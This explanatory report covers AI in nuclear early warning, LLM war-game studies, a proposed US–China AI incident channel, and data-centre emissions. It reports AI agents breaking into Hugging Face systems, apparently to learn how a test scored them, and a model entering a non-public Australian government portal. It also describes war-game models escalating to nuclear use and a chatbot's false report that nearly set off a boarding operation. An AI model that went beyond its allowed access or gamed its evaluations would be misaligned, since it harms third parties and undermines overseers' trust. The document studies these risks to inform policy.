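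People can die when operators trust automated systems too little as well as too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, after an automated aid made an error and crews had made a practice of relying on the automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the opposite happened in 1988, when the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes*, under stress, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the plane down. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad advice, but the two groups were equally prone to rejecting correct advice, which they did in about 45% of the trials analysed.

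### What language models recommend

A leader might also ask an AI system how to respond to a warning. The system would most likely be a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that learns from large amounts of text to generate text. Researchers have studied how these models behave in war games, where players act as governments in an invented crisis.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some form of escalation, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The models tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.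 One of the five was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, and the researchers reported its results separately because a military would be unlikely to use it.

Such results are hard to interpret without a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares 214 national-security experts, working in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same simulated crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and in the second round a new AI weapon misfires and kills some of the militia. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

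All the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. More worryingly, when the models wrote out a discussion among six simulated advisers with different backgrounds, the advisers hardly disagreed. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A leader who used such a model to hear both sides of an argument might therefore get only one.

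In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) tested newer models on nuclear crises specifically. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

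Payne reports that tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than on cities, occurred in 95% of games. The figure is the share of games in which at least one side reached the rung for limited nuclear use or a higher one. It does not mean that models chose nuclear weapons on 95% of turns or that 95% of games ended in all-out war. Two of the higher rungs are threats, so if Payne counted all the higher rungs, the number of games with an actual strike could be somewhat lower. He also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering using the weapons, in 95% of games.

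Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice after choosing lesser nuclear actions that the game randomly escalated to simulate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

The game's design partly explains this. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. The instructions also favored escalation. Players in one scenario read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and players in another read that "all options must be considered". Any player trying to win, whether a language model or a student, would learn to escalate.

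Payne's results on deadlines may be more useful than the headline figure. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of such matches. The deadline games also had different and more threatening storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Even so, a military that had tested this model only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it might behave under one.

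### What the simulations can show about real leaders

War games can show that a model's advice varies with the wording of a scenario, that models differ from each other, and that caution in one test does not guarantee caution in another. They cannot be used to estimate the probability of a nuclear war. The models in these studies faced no voters or generals and had no families to lose. Payne suggests that fear may have helped restrain human leaders since 1945, and that a model without it may treat a nuclear strike as just another move. He also points out that nobody has observed a great-power crisis in which leaders used nuclear weapons, so their restraint may be weaker than the record suggests.

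The experts in a war game are also an imperfect guide to how real leaders would act, because they know that nobody will die and most of them have never held the post they are playing. The companies behind all three of Payne's models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

None of these experiments puts a person and a model together in a nuclear crisis, which is the largest gap in the evidence. People in the aircraft studies received advice, but on a minor task, and the models in the nuclear games made every decision with nobody to overrule them. We can therefore only guess whether a president would follow a model that recommended a strike, or what effect a model that recommended waiting would have.

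### Other paths to escalation

AI could also push a crisis towards nuclear war without advising anyone. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set out six hypothetical scenarios for escalation involving AI "in, around, or against nuclear weapons". They think combining AI with nuclear weapons has a much higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone, which they expect to remain too costly and too hard to produce in sufficient numbers for some time.

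AI in nuclear systems brings new technical failures and operator errors, such as the mistaken warnings and uncritical approvals described above.

AI around nuclear weapons affects decisions less directly, by changing the conditions in which leaders make them. Even software for intelligence or logistics could do this. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders used a system called Maven to get targeting information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but against a country that does, a conventional campaign at that speed might destroy radars also used for nuclear warning before that country had worked out whether a nuclear strike was coming.

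A state could use AI to find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missiles, or to break into its nuclear command networks. This could be dangerous even if the AI didn't work. Maas and colleagues warn that AI may damage rivals' perceptions of strategic stability, the condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first. A government that believes its missiles are no longer safe may prepare to launch them sooner.

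These paths can reinforce each other. In the calculation above, the chance that an alarm was real depended on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a government thinks its rival can now find its submarines, it will think a first strike more likely, and it may believe an alarm it would previously have dismissed.

### How AI could make warning safer

The case for AI draws on the same history of false alarms. Better software might have caught both the 1983 error, when satellites mistook sunlight for missiles, and the 1980 chip fault, which made the missile count jump around in a way no real attack would. It could compare data from every satellite and radar within seconds and list innocent explanations for a signal.

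AI could help a great deal. With the figures used earlier, if a system raised a tenth as many false alarms, about half of all alarms would be for real attacks instead of 9%, and officers would face far fewer alarms. If faster analysis cut the time needed to assess a warning from five minutes to one, a leader would have four more minutes to call the other government or wait for data from a second sensor. Rivera and colleagues also mention the argument that models may decide less emotionally than people, but they leave open whether that is an advantage.

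The full benefit may not arrive, for two reasons. First, the leader may not get the saved minutes, because a rival with faster missiles could use them up or a military could plan to respond sooner. Second, good advice helps only if people believe it. A frightened commander could overrule a model that correctly identifies an alarm as a fault, as the crew of the *Vincennes* overruled their combat system. Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in 45% of trials, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

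AI seems most likely to help when it checks a warning of attack for errors, and most likely to do harm when it recommends how to respond to it. Dismissing a real warning would still be serious, but a country with missiles on submarines could retaliate later, whereas it could not take back a launch ordered on a false alarm.

### Which remedies would help

Separate sources of warning are the best-supported protection, since officers used them to expose the errors of 1979 and 1980. If a second system raised false alarms just as rarely and for unrelated reasons, both would do so in the same period only about once in a million periods, and a double alarm would mean an attack about 99% of the time. The United States already looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar. This benefit disappears if one AI model processes both streams, because a single flaw could then produce both alarms.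 Militaries could guard against this by keeping the software separate and having one officer judge the raw data without seeing the AI's output. Waiting for radar confirmation adds a few minutes' delay, because radars detect a missile later than satellites do.

Governments have accepted training more readily than other remedies. Under the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, states should reduce automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but China and Russia had not. The West Point results are consistent with training being effective but don't prove it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI deferred to it most, so a short course might move officers from ignorance to overconfidence.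 Practice with planted errors would probably teach them more, provided that exercise data doesn't enter the live system, as it did in 1979.

The war games are a reason to limit advisory tools. A military could let AI sort sensor data and search for faults but forbid it to recommend a nuclear response, and could test any tool under a deadline before adopting it. These limits would go further than most of the human-control pledges. But it is hard to separate information from advice, because a display that shows a 98% chance of attack with four minutes left is in effect a recommendation. No international rule makes this distinction, and Maas and colleagues noted in 2023 that many militaries had no clear safety standards for buying or developing AI.

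Longer decision time would do more than any other check, because the others all depend on it. A second sensor doesn't help a president who must decide before its data arrive. The United States and Russia both have submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so neither has to launch on a warning alone. Their leaders could adopt a policy of waiting until a nuclear explosion confirmed the warning. The main objection is that they might lose their land-based missiles while they waited, and so far both governments have preferred to keep the option of launching before an attack is confirmed.

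## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The Cold War false alarms began inside a country's own warning system, but AI agents could cause one from outside by breaking into a rival's network without anyone ordering an attack. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The rival might trace the intrusion to American or Chinese computers and would have to decide whether the other government was behind it. If the intruder had reached a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide, according to American and Chinese security experts in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

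Automated defences could make this worse. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of those experts, describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. AI might also help defenders trace an intrusion faster than human analysts can, though a quick but wrong answer would be more dangerous than a slow one.

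The US and China may have come close to a clash over a chatbot's report in the spring of 2026, during the war against Iran. An analyst in US Special Operations Command used the chatbot, which reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), gives this account based on CNN's reporting from four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

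### How long it took to trace OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Their main motive, which no foreign government would have guessed, was apparently to learn how the test was scoring them.

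Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, and Beijing had asked Washington about it on 14 July. American officials would have checked with their military and intelligence agencies, then sincerely but wrongly denied that the United States was involved. They could not have corrected the denial until six days later, and by then Beijing might have taken it for a lie.

In the second incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government data portal, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. It is unclear how soon OpenAI noticed the intrusion or told the Australian government. Australia,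 an American ally, was unlikely to mistake the intrusion for an act of war. OpenAI later paused some of its training (see the case on company promises).

### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks produced a proposal for a system to report AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi adopted the idea in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account.

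| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference is probably only branding, since Trump prefers the grander term. But it could matter if an American official later argued that the agreement didn't cover errors by an ordinary chatbot, like the one that misjudged the cargo ship, because it was not super intelligence.

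The Chinese account adds that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control, a broader version of the 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. It is therefore better judged as a confidence-building measure than as arms control. The leaders also promised faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), and the two militaries met to discuss this on 2–3 November.

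China had until then favoured broad international rules for AI. A reporter asked its foreign ministry whether this narrow arrangement meant China had adopted the American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to the Russian agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

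### What happened in November

In a speech in New York before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement affirmed human control of AI in general terms but did not list either topic as an area of work.

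After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had not discussed how to define the minimal safeguards they both favoured (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech). The Chinese government reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) found no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi's joint declaration with Putin that day did not mention AI.

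Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Taken literally, this would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, so the only evidence for it is one participant's account. Neither government has explained how such an agreement would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

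The exchange promised for November was a separate meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dated it 27 November, with Bessent and He in charge. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and any results do not seem to have become public by early December.

### What counts as an incident

Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents without defining them. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A low threshold would overwhelm the people on duty with reports. Huxiu cites a British count of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems got out of control, or about ten a day. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with national security. With a high threshold, each government could decide that incidents that embarrassed it were not serious enough to report.

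A definition of an incident based on its target would be easier to apply than one based on its cause. Jiang proposes special protection for nuclear command systems, energy, finance and healthcare. The governments could agree to report any suspected AI intrusion into such systems in the other country, whoever or whatever was responsible. An official could apply this rule within minutes, whereas OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to establish its cause.

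The governments also need to decide who makes first contact. Bessent described a channel through which a country would report incidents involving its own models. But Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so in a crisis the victim may well be the first to call. The channel would therefore also have to let a country ask whether the other's models were responsible for an incident.

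### Who answers, and what they can prove

Bessent and He, who lead the talks, are economic officials and do not command soldiers or cyber units. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, while several agencies share responsibility in Washington. Jiang wants a dedicated military line. That would get the message to the people who might otherwise retaliate, but they would not know what a private company's AI agents were doing. An American duty officer would therefore need a way to reach OpenAI or Anthropic at any hour, and the companies would need an obligation to answer.

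Sharing evidence is harder still. To show that an intrusion was an accident, a government might have to hand over records of what the agent did, which could reveal how capable the model is and which weaknesses it found. The victim would be just as reluctant to explain how it detected the intruder. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information.

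A dishonest government could also order an attack and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Logs might not show whether the claim is true, because their owner could have edited them. The most useful evidence may be that the activity stops when the caller said it would. This would not rule out a deliberate attack, but it would limit the damage and give the victim a reason to wait before responding.

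Neither government has said what should happen after an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people involved in the negotiations, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) calls for rules on how quickly a country must report an incident, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Such rules could also require the recipient to suspend any automated counter-attack for an agreed period, since otherwise one could go ahead despite a timely warning.

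### The Moscow hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea

Washington and Moscow created their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the leaders' messages took hours to arrive. They signed the agreement in June 1963 and had the line running by the end of August. It used teleprinters, so each side could translate a written text and think before answering. By early December 2026, the same amount of time had passed since the US–China agreement, and there was no sign of a working channel.

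The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as War on the Rocks recounts. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were going to help the crew, not to join the war. An AI channel would exist to carry this kind of message, but leaders might know less about what an AI system was doing than Johnson knew about his aircraft.

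Contact did not always ease tensions. In October 1973 the United States raised its nuclear alert level after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to the Middle East. When President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. The United States and Russia did not extend their crisis channels to cyber incidents until 2013. Barack Obama used the extended channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, but hackers had already stolen and leaked the emails of his party's officials.

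American and Soviet warships harassed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement about four years later, in May 1972. It barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and required them to signal dangerous manoeuvres. The two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and it could not stop deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the American ships had any right to be there.

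The naval agreement is a better model for the unfinished work on AI, because it settled what counted as dangerous behaviour and gave specialists a regular forum for arguing about it. However, its subject was easier than AI, because a captain knows at once when his ship has hit another.

### Whether anyone would pick up

China's record under its 1998 maritime agreement with the United States is discouraging. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the meetings held under that agreement, as well as talks between senior commanders and defence officials. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about it. The two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023.

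Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes such silence to the Chinese hierarchy. She says nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If she is right, better equipment won't help. The two governments could agree in advance on a few factual messages that a duty officer may send without asking permission, such as "this was not authorised and we are investigating", but Beijing would have to trust a junior official to send them.

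The problem is worse for questions than for warnings. If an American company's AI agents were out of control in a Chinese power grid, a warning from Washington could help as long as somebody read it, even if nobody replied. If the United States were the victim, as it was with the balloon, it would need an answer, and the record of getting answers is poor. Some evidence from 2026 is more hopeful. The September talks went ahead soon after American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models, and the Shenzhen meeting survived new American restrictions on chips. But these were trade disputes, and a dispute over Taiwan would be a much harder test.

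Critics are also right that a channel would not stop either country from building more capable agents or using them to attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a rule that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or other strategic infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed it, and Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Gilad Abiri's proposal, published by 财新网 (Caixin) in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), is more modest. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

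A limit on who may order an attack would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, because nobody ordered that attack. Safety duties for developers might have stopped them, and would do more good than a hotline if companies complied. But a channel is cheap and doesn't require either side to give up a weapon or reveal a model, so it need not wait for those duties. Former American officials argue in Chow's report that the talks would also give Washington some insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives it a self-interested and perhaps lasting reason to continue them.

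War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and three summits in 2026 without a published definition of an incident fit that description. Washington and Beijing could start testing a channel before they agree on a definition. Each could name an office to exchange test messages around the clock, as operators of the Moscow hotline did. If one side stopped answering during a dispute, the other would at least learn that the channel wasn't working before it needed it.

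## Data centres, emissions and climate rules

An AI agent that triggered a nuclear false alarm could do damage within minutes. AI's effect on the climate builds up over years, as power stations burn coal and gas to supply data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. The climate effect is also easier to measure, at least in its most direct form.

### How much electricity data centres use

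The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, while the world's electricity demand grew by 3%. Data centres still used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity that year.

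*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's April 2026 update, projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The IEA's projection a year earlier was 945 TWh. The forecast barely changed despite a year of heavy investment, partly because shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. Estimates for 2035 vary much more, from 700 to 1,700 TWh, according to Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Growth Means More Coal and Gas Plants, IEA Says* (2025).

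AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use. Data centres also store photos, stream films and run payrolls, often in the same buildings, and companies rarely publish the split. The IEA reports that consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Total data centre consumption rose by 70 TWh that year. If AI-focused centres accounted for the whole rise, they used 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or 43% of the 2025 total. The true figure was probably well below this rough ceiling, since other data centres were most likely growing too, although some AI also runs in ordinary centres.

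### From electricity to carbon dioxide

To convert electricity into emissions, one multiplies it by the grid's carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) released per kilowatt-hour. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes a year, which implies an intensity of 0.43 kg:

415 billion kWh × 0.43 kg per kWh ≈ 180 billion kg, or 180 million tonnes

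The fuel mix implies a similar figure. In *Energy supply for AI*, the IEA estimates that data centres get about 30% of their electricity from coal and 26% from gas, with nearly all the rest from renewables and nuclear power. Coal emits about 1 kg of CO2 per kWh and gas about 0.45 kg, so this mix should emit around 0.42 kg per kWh.

Burning fuel released about 35,000 million tonnes of CO2 worldwide in 2024, so data centres accounted for about 0.5%. In its central case, the IEA expects their emissions to grow by almost 80% by 2030. It expects their electricity use to grow faster than their emissions because grids are expected to become cleaner. The last two rows of the table are stress tests, not forecasts.

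| Year and assumption | Electricity (TWh) | Intensity (kg per kWh) | CO2 (million tonnes) | Compared with world total in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 0.43 | 180 | 0.5% |
| 2025, same intensity | 485 | 0.43 | 210 | 0.6% |
| 2030, IEA central case | 950 | 0.34 | 320 | 0.9% |
| 2030, grids no cleaner | 950 | 0.43 | 410 | 1.2% |
| 2030, all growth after 2025 from coal | 950 | 0.71 | 675 | 1.9% |

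Even the highest figure in the table is under 2% of world emissions. The IEA's latest central projection for data centres in 2035 is about 350 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Climate scientists' best estimate is that a trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so ten years at that rate would add less than 0.002°C.

The IEA's figure leaves out backup generators. It also omits the manufacture of chips, steel and cement for data centres, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, so the full footprint is larger, perhaps much larger. Data centres' emissions are rising while climate targets require a fall. The IEA names only two other sectors whose emissions will grow until 2030, road transport and aviation.

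### New gas plants and old coal plants

A grid's average carbon intensity can be a misleading guide to the emissions a large new customer will cause. Existing wind and solar farms already sell most of what they can generate, so the extra electricity has to come from burning more gas or coal or from new generating capacity. The IEA expects that renewables alone won't keep up with data centres' demand and that gas will often suit that steady demand best, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025). In Louisiana, regulators approved three gas plants in August 2025 to supply a data centre for Meta.

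Many American developers don't want to wait years for a grid connection and plan to generate their own power from gas. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may power data centres by 2030. Running at full output all year, they would emit about 60 to 110 million tonnes of CO2. Some of these emissions would replace those from the grid power that the data centres would otherwise have used. Much of this capacity may never be built. Only about a fifth of the projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building, turbines are scarce, and a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

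The evidence on coal is more mixed. Georgia Power, an American utility, won permission in 2025 to run coal units past their planned closure dates, citing growth in demand, mostly from data centres. But Donald Trump wanted to revive coal in any case, and data centres gave his government another argument for doing so. It is hard to say how many of these plants would have closed without AI.

Late regulation of gas plants is costly because an owner who has paid for a plant will want to run it for 30 years or more, even if the AI boom ends in a bust.

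### Cheaper oil, more driving and false claims

AI also helps companies find and extract fossil fuels. *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’*, a press article on AI's threat to the climate, cites an IEA estimate that AI could raise technically recoverable oil and gas reserves by 5% and cut the cost of a deepwater project by 10%. Larger reserves don't necessarily mean more oil is burned, because producers will leave it in the ground if nobody wants it at their price. But burning oil and gas releases nearly 20,000 million tonnes of CO2 a year, so if AI led the world to burn just 1% more, the extra emissions would roughly equal those of all data centres in 2024. Nobody has good data on whether this is happening. Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency* reports that guidance from a UN-backed initiative on climate information, launched in November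 2026, noted the lack of reliable figures on AI in coal, oil and gas extraction.

The rebound effect could cancel part of what AI saves. Suppose route-planning software cuts a car's fuel use per kilometre by 10%, and cheaper trips lead people to drive 5% more. Total fuel use falls to 0.90 × 1.05 = 94.5% of its previous level, so nearly half of the saving is lost. Driving about 11% more would lose all of it. The IEA warns of a stronger version, in which self-driving cars draw passengers away from buses and trains.

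Data centres look like an example of the rebound effect. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet total consumption keeps rising. This is partly because people now ask for videos, long chains of reasoning and work by agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. But this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since some of it would have come anyway as the models became more useful.

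AI might also raise energy use by making people richer. The IEA's modelling suggests that AI-driven growth could lift world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The same report estimates that AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by then if companies overcome the barriers to using it. Both figures come from models and their bases differ slightly, but they are close enough that the savings may not exceed the added demand.

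The evidence is weakest for climate disinformation. AI can produce false claims and fake disaster footage cheaply, and according to the UN-backed guidance, such images may spread faster than official warnings. But researchers have not measured whether these falsehoods weaken climate policy enough to raise emissions. There is also some evidence that AI can counter false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%.

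### What AI could save

AI could avoid far more emissions than data centres cause, according to the IEA, if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted applications that already exist. Heating and cooling controls can save around 10% of the energy they manage, better driving and routing 5% to 10%, and a better fuel mix in cement-making more than 2%. The IEA calculates that these and other applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, which is four times its central projection for data-centre emissions that year and three times its high one. The estimate excludes scientific breakthroughs, such as better batteries.

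On these figures, achieving just a quarter of the potential would offset the emissions of every data centre, including those that have nothing to do with AI. This is the best argument against treating AI as a climate danger, but the IEA is cautious about it. The agency sees "no momentum" that could ensure wide adoption and says the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Energy companies told it that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, and many also lack usable data or connected equipment. Even the full saving would equal only around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), far less than climate goals require.

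A team led by Nicholas Stern, the economist who wrote the British government's 2006 review of the costs of climate change, makes a more ambitious estimate. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) calculate that AI could avoid 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year by 2035 in three sectors, compared with emissions of 400 to 1,600 million tonnes from all data centres. They assume that low-carbon products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. They then judge how far AI would make each product cheaper, more attractive or easier to get, and use the curve to work out the change in its market share.

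| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Saving in 2035 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more of their capacity | 1,800 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market, not 8–14% | 900–3,000 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared trips, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 500–600 |

More than half of the highest total therefore depends on large numbers of people giving up meat and dairy within a decade. AI may well help chemists design a better substitute, but how quickly it spreads will also depend on shoppers and farmers. The estimated saving in the power sector is also generous. Software can reduce the amount of wind and solar power that grid operators turn away, but it can't provide solar power at night. The transport saving depends on shared trips, the opposite of what the IEA fears from self-driving cars.

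Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects and any use of AI that raises emissions, such as oil exploration. They say their aim was to estimate the potential savings. Systemiq, a consultancy where several of them work, holds the underlying data, which are not public, so outsiders cannot easily test the result. They also conclude that markets alone may not deliver the savings and want governments to direct AI towards achieving them.

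Both estimates compare the emissions saved by some uses of AI with the emissions of all data centres. This overstates AI's emissions, since much of what data centres do is not AI. The comparison also treats the savings and the emissions as linked, which they need not be. Software that spots a methane leak or adjusts a building's heating can be fairly small, so a government could slow the construction of giant centres for chatbots and video without losing many of these savings. A company could also build such centres and produce no savings at all.

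### European reporting duties

The European Union began by collecting data. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity and water use, share of renewable power and reuse of waste heat to a European database. The EU publishes national and EU-wide totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators don't have to report AI separately from other work, so the database can't be used to tell how much of the growth is due to AI.

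Under AI Act duties that began to apply in August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they have no direct measurement, they can calculate it from the computing power used. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The requirement mainly covers a model's development, and may reveal little about the electricity consumed afterwards by millions of users.

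Neither law limits emissions, so a company can run a very polluting data centre and comply in full as long as it reports accurately. The reports could still help grid planners, who otherwise rely on developers' own forecasts, and they came fairly early, before most of the expected growth. Their effect depends on what governments do with them.

### The pause in Texas

Texas took a much blunter approach on 3 August 2026, when its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the main state grid and said that none could go ahead until it was complete. In *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the Office of the Texas Governor reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record demand. About 90% came from data centres. ERCOT stopped its planning study the same day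 and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

The Texas order pausing data center interconnections might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that ran entirely on their own generators, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The obvious way for a developer in a hurry to avoid the pause was to build its own gas plant.

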